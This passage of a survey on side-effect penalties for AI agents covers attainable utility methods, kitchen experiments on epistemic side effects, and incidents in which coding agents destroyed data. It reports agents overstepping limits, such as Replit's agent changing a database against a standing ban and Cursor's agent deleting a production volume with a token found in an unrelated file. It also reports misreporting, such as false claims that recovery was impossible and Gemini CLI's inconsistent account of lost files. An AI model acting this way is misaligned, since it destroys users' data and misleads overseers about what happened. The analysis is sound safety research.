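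The second row of the table shows the problem with using the agent's own observations. An agent that has read the entry can report F whatever happens to the log, so overwriting the log incurs no penalty. At the gridworld settings, an agent would take a detour of about 100 steps to avoid a penalty of 0.34, but reading the entry first takes one step and lowers its score by less than 0.01 points. The penalty therefore gives the agent a good reason to read a record before destroying it, but not to tell anyone what it contained. To protect the colleague, the designer would have to compute her attainable value, which requires a model of what she can see and do.

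### The 2018 version

Turner's original proposal, the 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, defines utilities over histories. A utility function gives any sequence of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The attainable value of a utility is the highest expected score the agent could achieve over a fixed number of further steps, using its own model to predict each observation from the full history. The calculation excludes policies that depend on the full state, because the agent can act only on what it has seen.

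A utility of this kind can't refer to F directly, since F is not an observation. But suppose the recipient of the agent's report replies "right" or "wrong", and one of the utilities is 1 if the agent receives the reply "right". The attainable value of that utility is 1 before the unread entry is gone and 1/2 afterwards, so this version penalizes the agent for its own loss of information without needing a special term for it.

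If nothing the agent will ever observe depends on F, M's connection to F doesn't affect the attainable values. Overwriting M still changes some of them. For example, the chance that the agent's first look at M shows a 1 falls from 1/2 to 0. But the same would happen if M were a random digit that recorded nothing.

The post also scores only what happens after the action, mainly to separate what the agent could achieve from what it has already done. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a utility should be able to depend on the entire history of observations. This matters for records because, under the post's rule, no utility can reward the agent for correctly repeating what it saw before the action.

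Another comment in the same thread points out a drawback of using observations. The commenter compares a default action that amounts to turning off one's observations for an hour with releasing a sub-agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave the same way. An agent that judges both actions only by what it will see might barely be able to tell them apart. State-based rewards avoid this problem because they can depend on a vase in the next room or on whether robots have replaced the humans.

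Turner considered measuring what humanity could attain, but *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes that as complicated and uses the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy. The proxy is reasonable for vases, since a broken vase is broken for everyone. It is much weaker for information, because the agent and the people around it have seen different things. If the agent covers its own camera, it loses access to every utility that depends on the images. But if it covers a corridor camera whose pictures go only to a guard, its own attainable utilities may not change at all.

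The move to MDP states made the method much easier to test. Turner and colleagues could learn the auxiliary values with ordinary Q-learning and prove that the learning converges. But they gave up the restriction to what the agent has observed, so "what the agent could achieve" came to mean what it could achieve if it saw everything. They speculated that in partially observable environments, a few auxiliary rewards with some relevance to the task would be enough to make an agent conservative. In the record example, this is true only if the designer computes the values from observations rather than states.

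### What the agent sees in SafeLife

The 2020 paper applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid, creating or destroying cells, and earns rewards for tasks such as filling blue areas with grey cells or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green patterns already on the grid. The side effect score measures how far the final state of these patterns is from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

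Assigning a random reward to every state was no longer practical, because SafeLife has billions of states. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the game. They used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which was the only auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the attainable values of this reward over a million steps. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the penalty in place, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

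The researchers compared the result with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without any penalty:

| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Add grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Add grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

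These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Agents given a cruder penalty, on every departure from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in some tasks without random events, but they earned less reward, and usually none in the last task. A single auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more had helped in the gridworlds.

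At each step the agent observes a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself. The auxiliary reward uses shrunken images of the game screen, while all the other learning uses the game's internal representation of its state. Turner and colleagues state that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable domains, although the window might hide some facts from the agent. They also warn that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values.

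The auxiliary reward would do little to protect a log entry in any case. It is a single number that summarises a whole screen, so changing a few pixels probably makes little difference to it. It also depends only on the current image, so knowing what happened yesterday is useful to the agent only if that helps it bring about some image later.

### Learning a value function from observations

Schimpf and Fluri, two participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, argue that real environments are only partly observable and that side-effect methods have to handle this. They find that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all require complete observability as published. They think this is less of a problem for AUP, because it should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which doesn't require observing everything. They ran no experiments to test this argument.

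Whether it holds for the record depends on what the learned function takes as input. The agent in *Conservative Agency* updates its estimates towards

Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose that a programmer feeds the current observation into this rule in place of the state. If the agent writes 0 without looking, its next observation is blank, and if it does nothing, its next observation is also blank. The auxiliary reward is zero on that step either way. The rule therefore pulls both estimates towards the same number, and the penalty is again 0. This function has never had access to F, but it can't distinguish a log the agent has overwritten from one it has left alone.

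Memory solves this problem. If the function takes the whole history as input, or a good summary of it such as a belief, it can learn that reporting after a look always succeeds and that reporting after a blind write succeeds half the time. This requires that the agent looked, wrote and reported often enough during training, and that something that knew F marked its reports. That is easy to arrange in a simulator, but in an office nobody can mark reports about a fact whose only record the agent is about to overwrite, although the agent may be able to generalise from other logs.

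Schimpf and Fluri are right that AUP can use learned values without full observability. It will then protect, for the agent itself, whatever the agent's memory, training and auxiliary rewards allow it to value.

### When not looking lowers the penalty

When attainable value depends on knowledge, penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the agent from acquiring or sharing information. In the tape example, suppose that the recorder will wipe the tape on the next step. If the agent does nothing, it will have to guess which of two equally likely suspects was in the corridor, so its attainable value is 1/2. If it watches the tape now, the value is 1. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 1/2 for watching the tape but none for wiping it. If the designer uses the guard's attainable value instead, the agent receives the same penalty for telling him what is on the tape. Penalizing only losses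 would fix this, but it would also bring back the problem of the agent hiding to avoid shutdown.

An agent can also keep its penalty down by staying ignorant of what its action will do. Suppose a filing cabinet is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and turning the key switches it from one to the other. The auxiliary reward is 1 if the agent opens the cabinet on the next step and 0 otherwise. An agent that hasn't checked the lock has a 50% chance of success whether or not it turns the key, so the penalty for turning it is 0. An agent that has checked knows that turning the key will either reduce its chance from 1 to 0 or raise it from 0 to 1, so the penalty, before any scaling, is 1 in both cases. An agent whose task involves turning the key therefore does better if it never checks.

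Free information normally can't hurt a rational decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it can hurt this agent because the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens. The formula averages over everything the agent doesn't know before taking the absolute value, so possible gains cancel possible losses. A penalty computed from the true state is 1 whether or not the agent checks, which is an advantage of the state-based version.

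This cancellation does not occur when an action can only destroy information. Suppose the agent believes that a log entry records F with probability q and is otherwise a random digit, and that a label shows which. Overwriting the entry without reading the label carries a penalty of q/2. If the agent reads the label first and overwrites the entry regardless, the penalty is 1/2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which also averages q/2. Reading the label does not raise the average penalty, and it lets the agent leave the entry alone if it records F. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid looking only when an action might either help or harm, though many ordinary actions in an unfamiliar office are probably like that.

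### Future tasks and other scoring functions

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues depends even more on knowing the true state. At every step, it compares the agent's current state with the state a reference agent would have reached by following a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then pursue the same randomly chosen goal state, and the real agent earns the extra reward only once both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. Calculating this requires two complete states, one of which never occurred, and the number of steps from each to the goal. Schimpf and Fluri consider this method the most exposed of the three to accumulating uncertainty, because it simulates the default policy from the start of the episode.

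In the record example, the overwrite lowers this reward by an amount as small as its relative reachability penalty. The idea of a reference agent could still be useful. If the future task were to report F, and both agents had to rely on observations, the reference agent would read an untouched log and always succeed. The real agent would succeed half the time, so the overwrite would halve the expected reward for that task.

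*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* takes AUP in a different direction and drops value functions altogether. Each qᵢ in its penalty can be any function that gives a number to an action in a given state, such as the verdict of a smaller language model or a simple rule:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The baseline action a₀ may be to do nothing or to defer to a human. The agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. There is no scaling term, because the method adjusts λ as it goes:

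λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss observed after the action, between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the long-run rate of observed losses stays at or below α. In its experiments, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target rate on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The method also reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games.

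This freedom makes it possible to penalize information loss directly. One of the scoring functions could be a colleague's attainable uncertainty about F. It would be 0 bits if the agent does nothing and 1 bit if the agent overwrites the log, so overwriting the log would carry a penalty of 1 whether or not the agent had read the entry. Someone would still have to specify the colleague and the fact. Because the penalty is an absolute value, it would also apply if the agent told her something she couldn't otherwise have found out.

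The calibration has a weakness when actions destroy evidence, because λ responds only to losses that someone observes. After a violation that nobody notices, ℓₜ is 0 and λ falls by ηα, as it would after a harmless action. If the target is 5% and half of all violations destroy the evidence that they occurred, a controller that holds the observed rate at 5% allows a true rate of 10%.

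## The kitchen experiments on epistemic side effects

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation normally measure only what the agent itself could still do, so protecting a colleague's knowledge requires a model of what she can see and do. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) used such a model to train a robot in a small simulated kitchen. Unlike the sushi, vase and box worlds, the kitchen contains facts that somebody cannot see.

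### What counts as an epistemic side effect

Klassen and colleagues count a change in knowledge or beliefs as a side effect if the actor's objective did not explicitly specify it. Ordinary reward functions depend only on the state of the world, so almost any change to someone's beliefs qualifies.

A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true, so a person can lose knowledge without changing her mind. If someone secretly eats the cake she left in the fridge, she still believes she will have it after dinner, but she is now wrong.

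This is an example of a false belief, which an agent can also cause by giving out misinformation or by doing something that onlookers misread. It can cause ignorance by moving objects to unknown places. Even true beliefs can do harm. In one example, Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed and doesn't know there is a pandemic. His virtual assistant correctly tells him that the mall is open, so he goes there and catches the disease.

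Most of these effects involve one agent changing what another believes, but an agent's actions can also affect its own beliefs. Klassen and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and then no longer knows exactly where they are.

An epistemic side effect differs from information loss, which depends on what an observer could still find out. If the robot only has to turn round and look, its attainable uncertainty hasn't risen. Conversely, overwriting the log entry loses information but has little immediate effect on what a colleague knows. If she hasn't read the log, she is as unsure about the parcel after the write as before. At first she loses only her knowledge that the log is correct, and she forms a false belief about the parcel only if she later reads a wrong entry.

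McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see physical damage and respond to it, but they can't inspect someone's beliefs. This argument seems most convincing for false beliefs, because the person who holds one sees no reason to check it.

### Scoring the human's prospects

The method extends one that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) presented in *Be Considerate*. In that paper, one agent finishes its task before other agents begin theirs. At the end, it receives an extra reward for how well the others can expect to do from the state s′ it leaves behind:

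extra reward = α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that another agent can expect from a given state. The first agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the first agent gives up for the others.

In one of the paper's tests, cooking contaminates a kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' agent spent two extra steps disinfecting the kitchen because its extra reward depends on the other agents' abilities. An agent using the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues considered only its own abilities in the kitchen, so it spent one step on ordinary cleaning, and the next cook couldn't cook at all.

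Every agent in *Be Considerate* sees the whole state. In the later experiments, the robot still does, so it acts in an MDP. The human then acts in a POMDP with the same states, and she may do worse because of something she doesn't know.

This creates a problem for V. In a POMDP, a person's actions depend on her history, which isn't part of the state. Suppose the parcel did arrive, so F is 1, but the log entry M now reads 0. A colleague who read the log before the overwrite reports F correctly and earns 1 point, while one who reads it only now gets F wrong and earns 0. The state is the same in both cases, so no single number V(s) is right for both colleagues.

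Klassen and colleagues therefore use a history-state value, V(h, s), taken from Baisero and Amato. It is the total reward a person with history h can expect when the world is in state s. The history determines what she does, and the state determines what happens as a result. In the log example, V(h, s) is 1 for the first colleague and 0 for the second.

The robot's reward has two parts:

r′ = α₁ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) on every step

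plus γ · α₂ · E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)] on the last step

Here r is the reward for the robot's own task, α₁ is its weight, and h is what the human observed while the robot was working. The expectation E averages over the value functions the human might have.

V uses the policy the human is expected to follow, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility preservation assume the best possible policy. V therefore counts the loss to a colleague who trusts the log without suspecting that anyone has changed it. If the robot writes 0 whatever F is, she loses 1/2 point on average, the same as the attainable utility penalty computed from her observations. A robot that sees F and has a large enough α₂ would write 0 only when 0 is correct.

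The formula also rewards the robot for leaving the human better off than she was at the start. To prevent this, Klassen and colleagues suggest a cap:

min(E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)], E[V(⟨⟩, s₀)])

where s₀ is the initial state and ⟨⟩ is an empty history. *Be Considerate* instead caps each value function before averaging. Suppose that the human is equally likely to want the dishes or the utensils, and that rearranging the kitchen saves her four steps in one case and costs her four in the other. Her average is unchanged, so the newer cap gives no penalty. With separate caps, the gain doesn't count, and the average loss is two steps.

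Separate caps don't rule out all offsetting. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues warned in the 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* that an agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. Both caps also use the starting state as the baseline, which brings back the problem of interference.

### Five experiments

The kitchen is a grid with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then the human comes in. She can't see what the robot did or what is inside a closed cupboard. Every action costs the agent who takes it 1 point. The researchers set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, and trained three robots with Q-learning:

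- The plain robot has no extra reward.
- The state-based robot has the extra reward, but its designers calculated the human's value as if she could see everything.
- The history-state robot has the extra reward based on what she can actually see.

The table gives the extra cost to the human, in points:

| Experiment | History-state robot | Plain robot | State-based robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
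| B: she wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: she wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | cannot finish | 0 |
| D: a sign warns of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: a cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and can put them away in either cupboard. The human looks first where things used to be. The plain robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is fastest. The state-based robot puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, since a human who knew where things were would need fewer steps to get them from there. The history-state robot gives up 4 points to return everything to its original place.

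The state-based robot causes the human no trouble in A and C only because she happens to want the dishes, which it left in their usual cupboard. If the human in C had wanted the utensils, she would have checked the corner cupboard, found it empty and failed. Klassen and colleagues didn't run that case. In their experiments, the wrong assumption about what she sees adds a single step to her task.

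Experiment C also tests what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong, because the robot wrongly expects her to try the second cupboard. The history-state robot still does well, since putting things back where people expect them works for many search habits.

The weight α₂ may matter a good deal. Compared with moving everything to the right-hand cupboard, returning each item saves the human half a step on average. At a weight of 4.01, that half step is worth 2.005 points to the robot, just enough to justify two extra steps. The researchers may have chosen the weight for this reason, and they report no results for other weights.

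#### The wet floor

In D, the floor is wet. The human can't see this, but a sign in the middle of the kitchen warns her. If the robot goes over the sign, the sign falls, and she slips and loses 10 points. The history-state robot loses 2 points by going around it. At a weight of 4.01, her injury would reduce the robot's reward by about 40 points.

The state-based robot knocks the sign over. The workshop version of the study, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), explains that a human who can already see the wet floor doesn't need a sign. Under the state-based reward, the fallen sign does her no harm, so the robot has no reason to make a detour. It does exactly as badly as a robot with no concern for her.

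D most clearly shows a state-based penalty missing lost information, because the only thing the human needs that is lost when the sign is knocked over is the warning. The floor is as wet as before, and she can still walk everywhere she could before. In the cupboard experiments, moving a dish also changes how far she has to walk, so even the state-based reward partly reflects the harm. In D, the whole 10-point loss comes from her not knowing about the floor. The sign has the same role as the log entry, and the wet floor is the hidden fact.

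D also shows a weakness of attainable uncertainty. The human can still find out that the floor is wet by slipping on it, so if a fall counts as an observation, her attainable uncertainty may not rise at all. Unlike entropy, the history-state value accounts for the harm of finding out this way.

#### The expired food

In E, the human only needs the fridge, but the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, she sees the food but not that it has expired. She loses 3 points for the extra steps she takes to eat it and another 5 when it makes her sick. Only the history-state robot takes the one step needed to close the door. The state-based robot's imagined human would presumably see that the food has expired and leave it alone.

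This result counts against rewarding an agent for all the information it gives people. The human knows more about the kitchen when the door is open, so such a reward would favour leaving it open. A penalty on information loss wouldn't help either, because leaving the door open takes no information away from her.

But E doesn't show that information is bad for people who use it well. The human's listed rewards include nothing for eating, so she would lose 3 points for no benefit even if the food were fresh. She is harmed because the researchers gave her a policy of eating what she sees. A note that the food had expired might have protected her just as well, but the robot can't leave one.

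The workshop paper acknowledges a danger in having machines manage people's beliefs for their own good, such as a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting the reader. The robot that closes the cupboard follows similar reasoning, and whether this is acceptable depends heavily on how accurately the robot predicts what she would do.

### How much the experiments establish

The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and calculated their values. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out what a real person believes and will do. The workshop paper suggests that the robot could sample possible reward functions, train a simulated human on each and estimate her values. This assumes that the robot knows what the human can observe and that both have equivalent actions. The 2023 paper leaves the problem to future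 work, perhaps using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour.

The kitchen is deterministic and the robot sees everything in it, so the robot can't lose track of things it throws over its shoulder or overwrite a log whose contents it doesn't know. A robot that was uncertain about the state would have to average the human's value over the states it considers possible. The human sees nothing while the robot works, so h is empty in all five experiments. The experiments test how her limited view affects what she does afterwards, but not how the robot should behave when she watches it and draws conclusions.

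Klassen and colleagues point out that the reward contains no direct penalty for false beliefs, so the robot is not penalized for misleading the human about something that never affects her reward. The method also cannot easily represent a task whose whole purpose is to learn something, such as where an object is. A designer can sometimes work around this by rewarding a correct report, as in the log example.

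The robot receives the extra reward only when it finishes, so a robot that expects a large penalty might never finish. *Be Considerate* proves that this can't happen with an optimal policy if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy always finishes. The kitchen meets these conditions, but many real jobs don't, because they have no natural end.

### Preferences about beliefs

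Later in 2023, two of the three researchers tried representing beliefs explicitly in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023). The paper uses automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) had already used planning to limit physical side effects on other agents. The 2023 paper describes that earlier approach as adding, for each possible side effect, a preference that it not happen. An epistemic preference applies the same idea to beliefs. For example, a planner that has to move an object to the kitchen might prefer that Bob knows where it is.

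The paper defines four general types of preference, from the viewpoint of the agent making the plan:

- Truth: another agent correctly believes a statement.
- Misconception: another agent wrongly believes it.
- Oblivious: another agent considers it possible.
- Conscious: another agent believes it, whether or not it is true.

Each preference has a weight, which can be negative. A negative weight on misconceptions would penalize false beliefs directly, whatever their effect on anyone's reward. The researchers prove that they can translate a problem with these weighted preferences into an ordinary planning problem with the same optimal plans.

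The experiments used puzzles in which agents move around and share secrets. In one puzzle with four agents, the planner found a 4-step plan when it considered only the goal. With truth preferences, it found an 11-step plan that satisfied 15 of a possible 16. In a puzzle with eight agents, it satisfied 37 of a possible 64, and a longer search showed that it could have satisfied more. In the misconception tests, the planner gained by leaving agents with false beliefs. The experiments therefore show that the method can find plans that satisfy preferences about agents' beliefs, but not that it makes an agent safer. A slightly later workshop version, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, adds a claim to its abstract that these preferences benefit AI safety, but reports the same tests.

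The method wouldn't protect a log the planning agent hasn't read. A truth preference holds only if the agent believes the statement, so the researchers had to change both sets of puzzles so that the agent knew the secrets. An agent that hasn't read the log has no belief about F, so neither a truth preference nor a misconception preference about F holds before or after the overwrite. The planner's restricted language also has no "or", so it can't express that a colleague knows whether the parcel arrived without specifying which answer she believes.

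### Work since 2024

None of the papers found from 2024 to 2026 repeats the kitchen experiments with a more realistic human or a robot that can't see everything. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to the original method, in which everyone sees the state, and doesn't discuss epistemic side effects. Klassen's publication list doesn't include a follow-up either, but it omits this 2024 paper, so it may omit others.

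Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, combine a side-effect penalty with a reward for empathy. Their agent normally leaves vats intact but smashes one to rescue a person trapped inside. In a simple world with no one to rescue, about 99% of the vats survived. When someone was trapped, the agent rescued them in more than 99% of episodes. The researchers say the agent has a theory of mind, an ability to reason about other people's mental states. But it reasons about them by imagining itself in the trapped person's position, and the task never requires it to consider what that person knows.

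*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) discusses software agents that might reorganise stores of knowledge and so change what people can still find in them. This is much like moving the dishes, except that an agent could rearrange thousands of documents.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) proposes that agents give users a summary of any significant changes, especially irreversible ones, and sometimes warn them beforehand. In the cupboard experiments, a note about where the dishes were might have saved the robot most of its 4-point detour. A summary can't restore a log entry that the agent overwrote without reading, but the colleague could at least learn from it not to trust the log.

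## Software agents that deleted or overwrote data

An agent's summary of its changes helps only if it is accurate. Coding agents, which use a language model to write software and run commands, have accidentally destroyed people's data. Some then gave the owners wrong information about whether the data was recoverable.

### Replit's production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a database push, a command that usually changes a database's structure to match the code. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that this wiped everything. The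 ban was available to the agent in a file of project instructions, which it quoted after the deletion.

Lemkin wrote, in posts reprinted by LatestLY, that he was then told that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that all earlier versions were gone. According to the engineer Jack Vanlightly, the agent told him this. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Hackaday, however, reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

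Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data. He announced changes that included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

### Gemini CLI and the folder that may not have existed

The other case from that month is harder to reconstruct. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename its working folder and move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files into it.

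WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and never listed the destination to check that the folder was there. It then ran a command to move every file to the new location. Gupta argued that Windows renames a file when the destination of a move does not exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

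Gupta warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Several programmers doubted his analysis in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name and stops with an error. Another noted that the surviving file should have appeared in the output of the agent's later commands but didn't. They did not agree on a better explanation.

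In its closing message, the agent gave a third account, saying that its commands had sent the files to an unknown location. It also said that it could not search outside the project folder, and called the loss irreversible. These claims don't fit together well. If the files were elsewhere on the disk, they were only misplaced, like the keys in the drawers, and Gupta might still have found them with an ordinary search, which would not help if the files had overwritten each other. The agent could not tell which had happened because it could not look outside the project folder. WinBuzzer mentions no backup, and the agent's attempts to reverse the move failed.

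*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a clearer case of overwriting. A user had asked the agent to rename several hundred photographs but keep their bag and sequence numbers. The agent wrote a loop that relied on a variable available only in the bash command shell, but ran it in another shell, zsh. The variable was empty, so every photograph got the same name and replaced the previous one. About 883 files became one file of roughly 50 KB. Some 250 other files in the folder, which the user had told the agent to leave alone, were unharmed.

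### PocketOS and its backups

The best documented case from 2026 involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). In April, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

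The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The latest backup he could restore was three months old.

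When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane treats this text as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, though it can draw on the log of its earlier commands. Still, it seems the agent could have made the checks it listed.

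More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not customers set up their own. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Abdelwahab also disputes part of Crane's criticism, writing that Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious.

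Another customer had lost a volume in the same way eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Railway says it keeps disaster backups for all customers, so that customer's data may also have survived in a backup for a while.

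### What a state-based penalty would have charged

No side-effect penalty was running in any of these incidents. The analysis of how one would have penalized the agents' actions is this reference's own.

Relative reachability gives almost no penalty for the lost contents. A computer can write any string of bytes to a disk again, so a full-state policy could restore the database or the photographs exactly, even though nobody knows what to write. Without discounting, the penalty is zero, as it is for the overwritten log entry.

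Discounting doesn't help relative reachability with a large loss, even though rewriting 882 photographs takes longer than correcting one log entry. Suppose that each photograph was about 50 KB, or 400,000 bits, and that the agent can rewrite one per step. A state adds to the penalty only if it is closer to the intact folder than to the ruined one, which requires it to match the intact folder in at least one photograph. At most 883 in every 2^400,000 states do, so the average over all states is far too small for any practical weight β to make it matter.

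Unreachability, the simpler measure, depends only on how many steps it takes to return to the baseline. With a reachability discount of 0.99, a return that takes 882 writes has a reachability of about 0.0001, so the penalty is close to its maximum of 1. But the penalty also depends on what counts as a step. A coding agent can put many writes into one script, and if a single script could restore the whole folder, the penalty would drop to 0.01. Restoring the folder from a backup with one command would also give 0.01, so the penalty would be the same whether the owner has a backup or would have to guess every pixel.

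A commenter in the Hacker News discussion described an example of this difference. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, mangled a file while editing it, then wrote that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. The plan would have worked for a full-state policy, but too little of the original file was left in Copilot's context, the text the model can draw on at one time.

Attainable utility preservation computed over true states has the same gap. The relative reachability penalty for deleting a volume would be above zero if Railway never reuses a volume's identifier, but it would be just as high for an empty test volume. An agent trained with this penalty might delete fewer volumes of every kind, but it would have no particular reason to check which ones held the only copy of something.

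State-based penalties could have caught the PocketOS deletion in another way. If the inaction rollouts ran until Saturday, the branch after the deletion would include customers at the counter and staff who couldn't find their bookings. Rentals missed that Saturday can't happen on that date later, so some states become permanently unreachable. The penalty would then reflect lost business rather than lost records. To compute it, the designer would need a model of how the rental firms use the software, and the penalty still wouldn't protect records that nobody needed during the rollout.

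### Why a backup changes the answer

Attainable uncertainty depends on backups and other traces. Suppose that a rental firm has taken 20 bookings since its last backup, each equally likely to be for any of eight cars. Without other traces, losing the database leaves the firm with 20 × 3 = 60 bits of uncertainty about which customer gets which car. If confirmation emails name the car for 15 of the bookings, the other five leave 15 bits. If the firm instead has a complete and current backup, no uncertainty remains, and it loses only the time it takes to restore the data.

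The location of a backup matters as much as its age. A backup on the same volume as the database can restore a value that someone overwrites, but it is lost if an agent deletes the volume. Crane describes such a backup as being in the same "blast radius" as the original.

It also matters who can access the backup. On the Saturday, Railway could still recover PocketOS's data, but Crane could not, and the firms at the counter had even less information. Over one day, their attainable uncertainty had risen a great deal, but over a longer period it fell back close to zero because they could wait for Railway. A penalty computed for Railway's engineers might not have registered the deletion at all.

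Lemkin's case shows a gap in the measure. His attainable uncertainty hardly changed when the agent deleted the database or when he was told that recovery was impossible, because he could run the rollback at any time. The minimum in the definition includes the policy of trying the rollback, even if he believed it was pointless. If he had accepted that recovery was impossible, he would have lost the data in practice. The history-state value that Klassen and colleagues used in the kitchen example would reflect this loss.

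### Checkpoints, undo and their limits

Several coding agents now copy a project's files automatically. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the program saves a snapshot of the project when the user approves a tool that modifies files. It stores the snapshot in the user's home directory, in a hidden repository of Git, the standard system for keeping old versions of code. The examples given are tools that write a file or replace text in one. Gupta's files disappeared after shell commands, so it isn't clear that this feature would have saved them. The coding agent Cline takes a snapshot by default whenever it modifies a file or runs any command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*.

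Such a snapshot would have made the 883 photographs easy to restore, provided that they were in the project folder. It would have kept the original files, so nobody would have had to work out what the faulty loop had done. Cline's documentation is too optimistic in describing the harm from a mistake as "nearly zero". At PocketOS, the deleted volume was on Railway's servers, so a snapshot of the project files on the developer's machine would not have included it.

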